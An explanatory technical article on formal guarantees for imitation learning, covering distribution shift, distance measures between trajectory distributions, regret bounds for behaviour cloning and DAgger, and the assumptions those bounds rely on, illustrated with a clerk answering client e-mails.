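# Formal guarantees for imitation learners under distribution shift, and for imitators that defer when uncertain

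## What would it mean to guarantee that an imitator stays close to its demonstrator?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from examples of someone else acting. Engineers use it where good performance is easier to show than to specify. For example, nobody can write a complete scoring rule for driving through a town, but plenty of people can drive through one while a computer records the wheel and the pedals. It has long been used in self-driving cars and robotics. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the dominant framework for understanding how language models are trained, with human text as the demonstrations.

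A program that has learned this way eventually acts on its own, and whoever deploys it wants some assurance that events will go much as they would have gone with the teacher still in charge. Testing can provide part of that assurance, but only for failures common enough to show up in tests. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without one. For rarer failures the assurance has to come from a proof, which requires an exact definition of "much as they would have gone".

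### The setting

A software company might train a program to take over from a clerk who answers clients' e-mails. The program is the imitator, and the clerk is the demonstrator, meaning the person or policy whose actions the imitator should reproduce (many papers say "expert" or "mentor"). *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) uses a similar example, a sales representative who deals with potential clients by e-mail.

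At each step the imitator receives an observation (an incoming e-mail) and chooses an action (a reply). A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action, given everything observed so far. It uses probabilities because people are not perfectly consistent. The clerk may grant a borderline refund on Monday and refuse the same request on Thursday. A trajectory is one complete sequence of observations and actions, such as a day's correspondence. The horizon H is the number of steps in a trajectory, so H = 20 for a day with twenty e-mails.

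The simplest way to build the imitator is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to recorded demonstrations by ordinary supervised learning. The company chooses a class of candidate policies and picks the one that gives the highest probability to the clerk's replies in its archive of past correspondence. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse this method in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* and note that it is also the basis of language modelling. Like most work in the area, their analysis mainly assumes realizability, meaning that the clerk's true policy is one of the candidates. This assumption can fail in ordinary situations. For example, if the clerk also takes phone calls and decides refunds partly on what clients say in them, no policy that reads only e-mail will match the clerk exactly.

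### Two sources of distribution shift

An imitator's actions influence what it encounters next, whereas a program that sorts photographs has no influence over which photograph comes next. Cohen and colleagues give this influence as the reason deployment "could lose all resemblance to the training phase". Any difference between the situations seen in training and those met in deployment is called distribution shift.

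The imitator's own errors can cause distribution shift. Suppose the program sends a curt reply that the clerk would never have sent, and the client writes back angrily. Because the clerk is tactful, the archive holds few angry e-mails, so the imitator must now answer a kind of message it has little practice with. This makes another bad reply more likely, and small errors can compound over an episode. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of this in self-driving. A driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking a moment later, so a program fitted to recorded driving can come to rely on its previous action to predict the present one. If it then brakes by mistake, it goes on braking because the mistake feeds into its next decision.

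The environment can also change by itself. When the company releases a new product or a new law changes the refund rules, e-mails arrive that are unlike any in the archive. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) distinguish this cause from the learner's own errors in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, and point out that it would produce a shift even if imitation were perfect. More data from the old environment does not help much. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) observe in *Learning When to Stop* that if the situations the demonstrator meets in the old and new environments do not overlap at all, even an unlimited archive does not determine the right action in the new situations.

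If "perfect imitation" means matching the clerk in every possible situation, a perfect imitator would do as well as the clerk after the new product launch, because it would write the same replies. But the archive gives evidence of a match only in situations like those it contains.

### What a guarantee can bound

We can assign each trajectory a cost, with one unit for every reply that annoys a client and more for a reply that loses the account. The imitator's regret is its expected total cost minus the clerk's (papers that use rewards reverse the subtraction). In the usual setting, the learner sees only the clerk's replies and never the costs, so a useful regret bound has to hold for any costs within some range.

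Another approach leaves costs aside and compares the two probability distributions over trajectories, the one that arises when the clerk answers the mail and the one that arises when the imitator does. The probability of any trajectory is a product over its steps:

(probability that this e-mail arrives, given the past) × (probability that the policy sends this reply, given the past).

Replacing the clerk with the imitator changes only the second factor, provided that clients respond to a reply the same way whoever wrote it. Cohen and colleagues call this condition fairness. Under fairness, any difference between the distributions comes from the two policies, although it builds up over H steps.

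The remaining approach is to name a bad event, such as "someone outside the company receives the whole client database", and use its probability under the clerk to bound its probability under the imitator.

### Measuring the distance between distributions

Suppose a clerk can either grant or deny a borderline refund request. The clerk grants it with probability 10%, and the imitator grants it with probability 20%.

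Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Here it is 0.10. It lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the order of the distributions. It also bounds differences in expectation, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out, and therefore bounds regret. If trajectory costs range from 0 to C, the worst possible regret over all such cost functions is exactly C times the total variation distance between the trajectory distributions.

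KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, where the average is over the distribution named first. With the clerk first,

KL(clerk ‖ imitator) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) ≈ 0.037.

With the imitator first,

KL(imitator ‖ clerk) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.044.

The two orderings of the divergence can give similar values, but they can also differ greatly. Suppose the clerk never promises a client a feature that does not exist, and the imitator does so with probability 1% but otherwise behaves like the clerk. With the clerk first, the divergence is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. With the imitator first, it is infinite, because the calculation divides 0.01 by 0. A finite bound therefore rules out actions the clerk would never take only if the imitator comes first. Cohen and colleagues prove a bound with the imitator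 first, under a condition that holds with high probability.

The direction of the KL divergence also determines which situations it covers. Over a whole trajectory, the divergence is a sum of expected divergences at each step, averaged over the situations that arise under the first-named distribution. If the clerk comes first, those are the situations in the archive. Behaviour cloning aims to minimise this version, since its expected training loss differs from it only by a term that the learner cannot affect. If the imitator comes first, the situations are those that the imitator brings about, and somebody has to find out what the clerk would have done in them.

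Squared Hellinger distance is half the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities:

½ [(√0.1 − √0.2)² + (√0.9 − √0.8)²] ≈ 0.010.

Sriraman and colleagues use this form, which runs from 0 to 1. Foster and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, so their version runs from 0 to 2 and the constants in their theorems differ. This measure is convenient in proofs because it stays finite where KL divergence does not, and because the standard theory of maximum-likelihood fitting bounds it directly.

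Total variation is at least the (halved) squared Hellinger distance and at most the square root of twice that quantity. It is also at most the square root of half the KL divergence. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that neither total variation nor Hellinger distance gives an upper bound on KL divergence unless the ratios between the probabilities are bounded.

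The distance between an imitator and its demonstrator can be much larger over a trajectory than for one decision. The total variation distance between the clerk and the imitator is 0.10 for a single refund request, but 0.47 for a day of twenty unrelated requests. Per-step accuracy is therefore no substitute for a bound on the whole episode.

### A rare disaster

Suppose the clerk leaks the client database with probability one in a billion per day, the imitator does so with probability one in a million, and they otherwise behave identically. Suppose also that a day's harm ranges from 0 to 100 units and that a leak causes the full 100. The imitator's regret is then 100 × (10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁹), or about 0.0001 units a day, which is equivalent to one extra annoying reply every 27 years. If the imitator also spares clients one annoying reply every hundred days, its regret is negative and it does better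 than the clerk on average. But it is still a thousand times more likely to leak the database. A company running a million copies of it should expect about one leak a day, compared with one in roughly three years from a million clerks.

A cost of 100 units is arguably far too low for such a leak, so suppose it is a billion. The clerk's expected daily cost from leaks is then 1 unit and the imitator's is 1,000, so the regret is no longer small. But C, the cap on costs, must also rise to a billion, and a proof that total variation is below 0.01 then guarantees only that the regret is below ten million units a day. Raising the cap enough for leaks to noticeably affect the average cost therefore makes the bound too loose to use.

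The distances between distributions are only somewhat better. Sorting all trajectories into "leak" and "no leak" cannot increase any of these distances, so we can calculate how likely the leak could become while each distance stays at 0.01.

| Measure | Refund: 10% against 20% | Leak: 10⁻⁹ against 10⁻⁶ | Highest leak probability if the measure is 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.0000010 | 1% |
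| KL, clerk first | 0.037 | 0.0000010 | 1% |
| KL, imitator first | 0.044 | 0.0000059 | 0.08% |
| Squared Hellinger (halved) | 0.010 | 0.0000005 | 2% |

Every entry in the leak column is tiny, so any realistic bound on these measures would allow the thousandfold increase. The increases permitted in the last column are much larger, since even 0.08% is 800,000 times the clerk's rate.

The measures differ in how the ceiling responds when the event becomes rarer under the clerk. With total variation, it hardly moves. For Hellinger distance, an inequality in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) gives a lower ceiling for rare events than converting to total variation first (about 4% instead of 14% in this case), but that ceiling also stays about the same however rare the event becomes. With KL divergence, if the imitator is the first argument, the ceiling falls, but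 slowly. If the clerk's leak probability were a billionth of a billionth, the ceiling would fall from 0.08% to 0.03%.

Ideally, a guarantee would limit the ratio between a trajectory's probability under the imitator and its probability under the clerk. If every trajectory were at most ten times as likely under the imitator, every disaster would be too. Spencer and colleagues use a similar ratio, between how often the learner and the demonstrator visit each state, but they assume rather than prove that it is bounded. Cohen and colleagues instead prove an upper bound on the probability that the imitator causes the bad event. This bound approaches zero as the clerk's probability of causing the event does, but much more slowly.

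They argue that such bounds matter because people keep truly devastating events very unlikely, so an event's rarity under a human demonstrator hints at how bad it may be. On this view, a rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% should worry us much less than a rise from 10⁻⁹ to 1%. This is too strong as a rule about events in general, since nearly any particular long e-mail is a one-in-a-billion event and almost all of them are harmless. The argument is more convincing as a reason for caution when nobody can list the disasters beforehand, because a bound that covers all unlikely events also covers the unlisted disasters among them.

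### The demonstrator's faults

All of these quantities compare the imitator with the clerk, not with a standard of good conduct. Foster and colleagues stress that their demonstrator is an arbitrary policy, "not assumed to be optimal", and Goel and colleagues make the same choice. If the clerk overcharges foreign clients, an imitator with zero regret and zero distance overcharges them too. If the clerk leaks the database once in a thousand days, a guarantee that the imitator leaks it no more often still allows leaks at that rate. After a change of environment, the comparison is with the clerk in the new environment, where the clerk may not know how to do the job well.

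Sriraman and colleagues try to do better than the recorded behaviour. They suppose that at each step the demonstrator follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η and a noise policy with probability η, and they measure the imitator against the clean one. At 5% noise, only about 0.6% of hundred-step records are free of slips, and if the learner has only noisy records, the number it needs grows exponentially with the horizon. The requirement grows only polynomially if the learner can ask the noisy demonstrator about situations it reaches by itself. Even then, the imitator improves on the demonstrator only by avoiding random slips. The clerk's habit of overcharging foreign clients is part of the clean policy, so an imitator that meets the stricter standard will overcharge them too.

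## How far can an imitator drift when deployment matches training?

If the same clients keep writing about the same products under the same refund rules, the imitator's own errors are the only source of distribution shift. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these errors can compound until regret grows with the square of the horizon. For years this was the main theoretical argument against behaviour cloning. Foster and colleagues have since proved a much better bound for the same method. Both results are correct, and deriving them helps show why.

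### The quadratic bound

Suppose a negotiation with one client takes H = 100 e-mails, and each e-mail incurs a loss between 0 and 1. For simplicity, assume the clerk is deterministic and always gives the same reply in the same situation. Let ε be the probability that the imitator's reply differs from the clerk's, averaged over the 100 steps and the situations the clerk encounters. The company can estimate ε by testing the imitator on a held-out part of its archive.

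As long as the imitator has matched the clerk at every step, it is in a situation that the clerk would also have reached. Its error rate in the clerk's situations therefore limits the chance of a first slip, and over the whole negotiation that chance is at most Hε. After a slip, the proof assumes the worst, which is that every remaining e-mail costs the full unit. At most H e-mails remain, so

regret ≤ Hε × H = H²ε.

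With ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 units out of a possible 100. Suppose the client takes offence at the first wrong reply and everything after it is wasted. If the risk of a slip is 0.1% at every step, about 9.5% of negotiations contain one. A slip ruins about half of the e-mails on average, so the expected loss is about 4.9 units. If each slip ruined only the e-mail in which it occurred, the expected loss would be 0.1 units.

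The loss reaches the full 10 if all the errors fall on the opening e-mail. An imitator that gets the opening wrong 10% of the time and is otherwise perfect still has ε = 0.001, but it loses all 100 units in one negotiation out of ten. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from the earlier paper with exactly this loss. So no proof that uses only ε can give a better bound.

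### Labels on the learner's own situations

The weakness of ε is that it describes the clerk's situations, while the imitator has to cope with its own. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) that gathers training data where the imitator actually goes:

1. The clerk handles some negotiations, and the company trains a first policy on the record.
2. The current policy answers the mail, and the company records every situation it reaches.
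3. For each of those situations, the clerk writes down the reply that the clerk would have sent. Nobody sends these replies. They serve only as labels.
4. The company adds them to the archive and trains the next policy on everything collected so far.
5. After N rounds of steps 2 to 4, the company keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

If the first policy offends a client, the archive soon contains the client's angry e-mail and the clerk's tactful answer, which the next policy can copy. In an optional variant, the clerk takes over at some randomly chosen steps in early rounds, because bad early policies get into situations that better ones never reach. In tests by Ross and colleagues, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a 3D racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

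The guarantee for this approach depends on a quantity called recoverability, μ. This is the largest extra cost that a single wrong reply can cause if the clerk takes over immediately afterwards. Let ε now stand for the error rate in the imitator's own situations. Then

regret ≤ μHε.

To prove this, suppose the imitator answers the first t e-mails and the clerk answers the rest. The clerk answers every e-mail when t = 0, and the imitator does when t = 100. Raising t by one changes who writes a single reply, and the clerk writes all later replies either way. The cost changes only if the imitator's reply differs from the clerk's, and it then rises by at most μ. Adding up the hundred changes gives the bound.

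With ε = 0.001, if a wrong reply sets the clerk back by at most μ = 2 units, the regret is at most 0.2. If nobody can placate an offended client, μ is as high as 100 and the bound is 10 again. So labels on the learner's own situations are valuable to the extent that the demonstrator could have repaired the damage, and no demonstrator could repair the leak of a client database.

This bound still requires a policy with few errors in its own situations, and such a policy is hard to find directly because every change to the policy also changes the situations. Ross and colleagues use a result from online learning, the study of learners that must commit to a choice in each round before they see its loss. Good online algorithms have an average loss that approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In DAgger, the loss in each round is the policy's disagreement with the clerk in the situations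 it has just reached. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, restate the resulting bound as

regret ≤ μH × (error rate of the best single candidate on the pooled situations + average shortfall of the online learner).

The original proof that the shortfall shrinks assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl, and a count of errors does not have this shape. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, constructed a problem in which every candidate errs in nearly all of the situations it brings about, although one fixed candidate would err in at most half of the pooled situations. A learner that commits to one candidate per round therefore never does as well as that fixed candidate. Li and Zhang fix this by drawing a new candidate from a weighted mixture at every step of the episode.

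DAgger is also a lot of work for the clerk, who has to label every situation, although some later methods require labels only when the imitator is uncertain.

### Counting ruined episodes instead of wrong steps

Foster and colleagues returned to plain behaviour cloning and analysed it with the logarithmic loss. A candidate policy's loss on each recorded reply is log(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gives that reply. Because probabilities multiply over an episode, the candidate with the lowest total loss is the one that gives the recorded episodes, as wholes, the highest probability.

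The argument is simplest when all the candidates are deterministic and the clerk's policy is among them. A candidate that would have sent a different reply even once gives a recorded reply probability zero, so its loss is infinite and it is out. Let ρ be the probability that a candidate disagrees with the clerk at least once in an episode. It survives n recorded episodes with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ρn). If the class Π contains |Π| candidates, the chance that any candidate with disagreement ρ or more survives is at most |Π|e^(−ρn). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ gives, for the surviving candidates,

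ρ ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

The imitator and the clerk earn the same reward unless they disagree somewhere. So if an episode's total reward lies between 0 and R, the regret is at most Rρ. The horizon does not appear in either step.

This works because ρ is the same whether the clerk or the imitator answers the e-mails. The two see identical situations up to their first disagreement, so an episode that contains a disagreement when the clerk answers also contains one when the imitator does. The error rate per step can depend on who answers, because the two may see quite different e-mails after that disagreement.

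Foster and colleagues also cover candidates that choose at random, for which a single mismatch proves nothing. They show that log-loss training brings the squared Hellinger distance between the two trajectory distributions (without the factor of one half) down to 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. For a deterministic demonstrator, the regret is at most 4R times this distance. Their combined theorem is

regret ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

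With a million candidates, δ = 1%, R = 100 and 10,000 recorded negotiations, this comes to about 1.5 units, while the simpler argument for deterministic candidates gives 0.18.

### Why the quadratic bound still holds

The inequality regret ≤ H²ε applies to any imitator with error rate ε, however it was trained. The older analysis turned it into a bound based on the amount of data by showing that n demonstrations reduce ε to about ln(|Π|/δ)/n, then multiplying by H². With a million candidates and 185 demonstrations, this gives ε ≤ 0.1 and a regret of up to 1,000 units in the negotiation, although regret there cannot exceed 100.

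For a policy trained with log loss, the two worst cases in that calculation cannot occur together. Compounding does the most damage when each slip spoils a different episode, but slips spread that thinly are also easy to detect. The imitator that slips 0.1% of the time at every step disagrees with the clerk in 9.5% of negotiations, and 185 recorded negotiations are enough to eliminate every such candidate with 99% confidence. Slips concentrated in a few rare negotiations are harder to detect, because the archive may not include those negotiations. In that case the per-step error rate already counts nearly all the damage, so compounding adds little.

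The improvement also requires a policy class whose size does not grow with the horizon. This assumption is reasonable if one network chooses the reply at every step, as in a language model. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, log|Π| is proportional to H and the quadratic dependence on H returns.

The table gives the bounds when rewards can accumulate at every step, so R = H. L is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, and L₁ is the same quantity when the candidates cover only one step. The bounds omit constants and minor logarithmic factors.

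| Method | Demonstrator | Policy across steps | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning, older analysis | Deterministic | Shared | H²L/n |
| Behaviour cloning, log loss | Deterministic | Shared | HL/n |
| DAgger | Deterministic | Shared | μHL/n |
| Behaviour cloning, log loss | Deterministic | Separate | H²L₁/n |
| DAgger | Deterministic | Separate | μHL₁/n |
| Behaviour cloning, log loss | Stochastic | Shared | H√(L/n) |

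DAgger keeps an advantage when the policies are separate and mistakes are recoverable, but it has no general advantage when the policy is shared. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which mistakes are easy to recover from. They prove that every learner still has regret of at least order H/n, even if it can question the demonstrator.

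Their experiments fit the theory. They trained imitators on a simulated walking robot with horizons from 50 to 500 steps and on the Atari game BeamRider with horizons from 50 to 300. They scaled the rewards so that the total did not depend on the horizon. As episodes got longer, regret stayed about the same on the robot and fell slightly on BeamRider.

Getting a useful number out of the theorem is harder for a large network. A billion parameters of 16 bits each allow up to 2^(16 billion) policies, so ln|Π| is about 11 billion. Bringing the bound down to a tenth of R would take roughly 900 billion demonstrations. Counting nearly identical policies as one would lower this figure. Even so, the theorem is better evidence about how regret scales with the horizon than about how large it is for any particular system.

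### Demonstrators who vary their replies

A clerk who grants some borderline refunds and refuses others is harder to imitate. No single reply can rule out a candidate, and telling a clerk who grants 10% of requests from one who grants 11% takes thousands of examples. For stochastic demonstrators, the main term in Foster and colleagues' bound is

√(σ² ln(|Π|/δ)/n),

where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the total reward. It is zero if the clerk only varies the greeting and no client cares, and it never exceeds R². In the worst case, halving the regret takes four times as many demonstrations, whereas twice as many suffice for a deterministic clerk. With the earlier figures and constants ignored, the bound is about 4.3 units. No algorithm can avoid the slower rate in general, even if it can question the demonstrator.

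Unlikely events are an exception. An inequality that Foster and colleagues use in their proof bounds the probability of any event under the imitator by the squared Hellinger distance between imitator and clerk plus twice the event's probability under the clerk. The squared distance shrinks at the fast rate even for a stochastic clerk. After 10,000 demonstrations, with the same million candidates, the probability that the imitator leaks the client database is at most 0.37% plus twice the clerk's rate.

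For a clerk who leaks it once in a billion negotiations, 0.37% is a weak assurance. Reducing the added term to one in a million would take about 37 million demonstrations, while direct testing would need only about three million runs without a leak to support a similar claim. The proof therefore does not make rare failures easier to rule out, but it has two advantages over testing. It covers every unlikely event at once, and its data come from the clerk, so no client has to deal with an untested imitator.

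### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

All of these log-loss bounds assume realizability. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found that without this assumption, the bounds depend on the horizon again.

Suppose only two candidates are available for the hundred-e-mail negotiation. Candidate A copies the clerk perfectly except in one negotiation out of 10,000, where it gives each of the clerk's replies a probability of only 10%. Candidate B gives the clerk's reply a probability of 99.98% at every step. A departs from the clerk in 0.01% of negotiations and B in 2%, so A is the better imitator. But A's average log loss per negotiation is 0.0001 × 100 × ln 10, or about 0.023, and B's is about 0.020. Training picks B, and more data will not change that, because the log loss counts each of the hundred bad predictions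 in A's rare failures separately.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the squared Hellinger distance of the chosen policy can exceed that of the best candidate by a factor of order H, and by more if candidates give the demonstrator's actions very low probabilities. If some candidate gives them probability zero, the factor can be infinite. The regret bound scales with the square root of the squared distance, so at H = 100 a factor of 100 would make the bound about ten times larger.

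Adjusting the loss does not help much. Rohatgi and colleagues show that any method that adds up separate losses for each step must lose a factor of order H on some problems. Their proof also covers some interactive methods that train one step at a time. However, the problem they construct has an exponentially small mismatch between the demonstrator and the best candidate, so it remains open how much these methods lose under larger mismatches.

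A different method, the ρ-estimator from statistics, compares candidates in pairs on whole episodes and limits how much any one episode can count. It loses only a constant factor, but it must find the candidate whose worst comparison with another candidate is least bad, which is impractical for large classes.

Rohatgi and colleagues also argue that no fast algorithm can do much better than per-step training, even for a simple kind of language model. This result assumes that Learning Parities with Noise is hard. The task is to tell random bits from noisy records of whether certain hidden bits add up to an even or odd number. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof checked by the software Lean. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* describes the refutation as an algorithm that solves the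 logic problem 3-SAT in sub-exponential, but not polynomial, time. The refutation does not directly settle how hard noisy parities are, so the impossibility result remains conditional. The impossibility result also does not apply if the learner can see the demonstrator's probabilities, as it often can when the demonstrator is another language model.

### Learners too small to represent the demonstrator

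Interaction can help when a small model has to imitate a larger one. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the learner may only need to represent the demonstrator's value function, not its policy. The value function gives the expected future reward of each action if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. Suppose the clerk picks among five greetings according to a complicated habit that no client notices. A policy that reproduces the habit has to be complicated too, but the value function only has to record that all five greetings are equally good.

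The OVI algorithm trains a separate policy for each step, in order, fixing each one before training the next on the situations that the earlier policies produce. It queries the demonstrator for actions in those situations. It then searches its class of value functions for the one under which the current policy does worst relative to the demonstrator, and adjusts the policy to reduce the gap. A policy that does nearly as well as the demonstrator under every value function in the class also does so under the true one.

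Viano and colleagues prove that the number of queries grows polynomially with the horizon, but the polynomial is steep. For H = 100, two actions, a million candidate value functions and a target regret of a tenth of R, the formula gives more than 10¹⁵ queries before constants. They also prove that interaction is necessary, because without further assumptions, a learner with only recorded demonstrations needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the demonstrator's policy class.

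In practice, OVI needs far less data than the bound suggests. In simulated control tasks with a demonstrator network 64 units wide, it earned higher rewards than behaviour cloning and DAgger with ten rounds of queries, especially when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's.

OVI matches the demonstrator's reward without matching the situations that the demonstrator gets into, which is an important loss for safety. Its guarantee therefore bounds regret for the rewards that the value functions describe, but not how often some other unlikely event occurs.

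### Demonstrators who make random slips

Sriraman and colleagues found a benefit of interaction that does not depend on the size of the learner. When the demonstrator slips with probability η at each step, recorded demonstrations rarely show what happens late in a clean episode, so they are a poor guide to the demonstrator's clean policy. If the candidate policies differ only in how they close a negotiation that has had no slips so far, nearly every record containing a slip is useless for telling them apart. The required number of records is proportional to (1 − η)^−(H+2). With η = 0.05, this factor is about 190 at H = 100 and about 2 × 10²² at H = 1,000.

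An interactive learner chooses its own actions, queries the noisy demonstrator at each step, and uses the demonstrator's action only as a label. A slip by the demonstrator therefore corrupts one label but does not affect the rest of the episode.

Language-model developers use a related method called on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model scores each token (a word or word fragment) given what the student has written so far. The analysis by Sriraman and colleagues supports a version in which the student generates text as it will when deployed, for instance by always choosing its most likely token, and training compares the teacher with a student to which the same noise has been added.

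If the noise level and the distribution of the slips are known, the number of rounds an interactive learner needs grows as H² log|Π| divided by the square of the target regret. This is far better than exponential growth at long horizons, but with 5% noise, R = 1 and a target regret of 0.1, it only becomes the smaller of the two at around 260 steps, ignoring constants. If the clean policy is deterministic, the number of rounds does not depend on the horizon, and the noise does not need to be known in advance, provided that there is not too much of it and that it does not concentrate on one wrong action.

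Sriraman and colleagues tested their version on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a demonstrator that made mistakes 20% of the time, and on school mathematics problems, with a teacher model set to answer very erratically. Their version clearly outperformed both behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation. When the demonstrations had little noise, the methods performed about equally well.

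### Continuous actions

An imitator can match the clerk's e-mail replies exactly because they are sequences of discrete tokens, but a driver's steering angle is a real number. If the driver turns the wheel by 3.17 degrees and the imitator turns it by 3.1700001, they disagree, and they will disagree at nearly every other step too. The probability ρ of at least one disagreement is then 1 and the Hellinger distance is at its maximum, so the bound on regret is no better than R, however well the imitator drives.

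With continuous actions, drift depends on how small differences grow. If a deviation increases by 20% at each step, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre becomes about 83 metres after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the imitator's error can grow exponentially with the horizon even in stable, smooth systems, if the demonstrator and the imitator both follow simple policies. If the system itself may be unstable, no method that relies only on recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential growth.

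A likely reason is that a good driver hardly ever deviates, so recordings of one show very little about how to correct a deviation. An imitator can fit the recordings closely and still respond to a small drift in a way that enlarges it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* also shows that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids the compounding if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, which fits this explanation. More flexible policies also seem to help.

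Many robotics systems quantize continuous actions, for example by sorting steering angles into narrow bins and predicting the bin. The number of possible actions is then finite, so exact matches are possible and log-loss training works again. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) prove that this recovers the statistical rates of Foster and colleagues, plus a term for the rounding error that grows only polynomially with the horizon. More demonstrations do not reduce this term, because the imitator always rounds its actions and the driver did not.

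The proof assumes stable dynamics, meaning that the effect of a small difference in action fades over time. If 90% of the effect remains after each step, the accumulated deviation never exceeds ten times the rounding error, however long the drive. The proof also assumes that the quantized policies are smooth in the sense that two nearly identical situations lead to nearly the same action, except with a small probability. Otherwise a slight deviation could make the imitator choose a completely different manoeuvre.

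Cao and Xie show that the choice of bins can affect whether the smoothness condition holds. Methods that learn a set of representative actions from data can have a small average rounding error on the demonstrations but still violate the condition, which can lead to large regret. Bins of fixed width are safer in this respect. A learner doesn't need the smoothness condition if it also models how the system responds to its actions, but the dynamics must still be stable.

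## Where do these bounds assume that the future resembles the past?

The simplest guarantee for behaviour cloning is

ρ ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n,

where ρ is the probability that the imitator and the clerk disagree at least once in an episode. With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded negotiations and δ = 1%, ρ is at most 0.18%. The proof takes only a few lines, and almost every line assumes that the imitator's job will resemble the archive in some respect.

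### Episodes that are independent and start afresh

A candidate with disagreement ρ survives n recorded episodes with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ only if the episodes are independent draws from one fixed distribution (the i.i.d. assumption). This assumption applies to whole episodes, so the e-mails within one negotiation can depend on each other in any way. However, longer episodes do not in general reduce the error, as Foster and colleagues point out, so 10,000 negotiations of 100 e-mails count as 10,000 examples, not a million.

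Suppose the 10,000 negotiations come from only 100 clients, each of whom asks for nearly the same thing every time. The archive then contains about as much information as 100 independent negotiations. The bound on ρ rises from 0.18% to 18%. The more general bound, which also covers candidates that choose at random, rises from 1.5 units of regret to 153, which tells us nothing because regret cannot exceed 100.

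Independent episodes also need an environment that restarts. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a driver has such an environment only if they get a new car after every crash. Client relationships don't restart either. If the imitator offends a client in March, the April negotiation begins in a situation that the clerk would not have created, and ρ no longer describes the chance of an error there. The company could treat each year of correspondence as one long episode, but five years of records would then give n = 5 and a bound of ρ ≤ 3.7, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The company could also train the imitator in a simulator that restarts, though Cohen and colleagues doubt that a simulation could anticipate what real clients will want.

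Some earlier proofs assume that a deterministic policy can match the demonstrator's results almost exactly, and some assume realizability or recoverable mistakes. The proof for DAgger needs none of these assumptions, but all the proofs, including DAgger's, assume repeated access to identical copies of the environment.

### Conditions that stay the same

ρ is the probability of a disagreement in the environment where the clerk worked. That probability changes when the company launches a new product, and the archive bounds only the old value. If the launch shifts the distribution of the clerk's negotiations by a total variation distance of at most 0.05, the probability of a disagreement rises by at most five percentage points. The bound then rises from 0.18% to 5.18%, and more demonstrations from before the launch cannot reduce the five points added for the shift.

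The archive can also misrepresent an environment that has not changed. For example, the mail software might keep every complaint but delete routine orders after a month. Each recorded reply is still the clerk's own, but complaints are far more common in the archive than at work, so an error rate measured on the archive is not the error rate on the job. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*. They note that behaviour cloning has no performance guarantee when the mix of situations in the data differs greatly from the mix the imitator will face. Their method trains the imitator against the worst mix that some policy could bring about, with a penalty for mixes far from the recorded one, which limits the protection to mixes fairly close to the archive. It did better than existing methods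 in their tests, which included a grid of four rooms where the data over-represented some rooms.

The bounds also assume that the clerk's way of answering doesn't change. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the right label for each input is the same in training and in use, and gives a change in the law as a case where this fails. If the company tightens its refund rules, the clerk starts refusing kinds of requests that were granted in the archive. The bound still holds, but it compares the imitator with last year's clerk, and a larger archive from last year makes the outdated reply more certain.

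### A cap on losses and a class that contains the clerk

The proof bounds regret by multiplying ρ by R, the range of the total reward in one episode. The company has to choose R based on how large a loss an e-mail could cause. If it later lets the program sign contracts, and a bad contract loses a million units where the worst e-mail lost 100, the same 0.18% allows a regret of 1,800 units instead of 0.18. Without a cap on losses, the regret can be infinite however small ρ is. For example, if a wrong reply loses 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8 and so on, each of the infinitely many possibilities adds one unit to the expected loss, so the expected loss is infinite.

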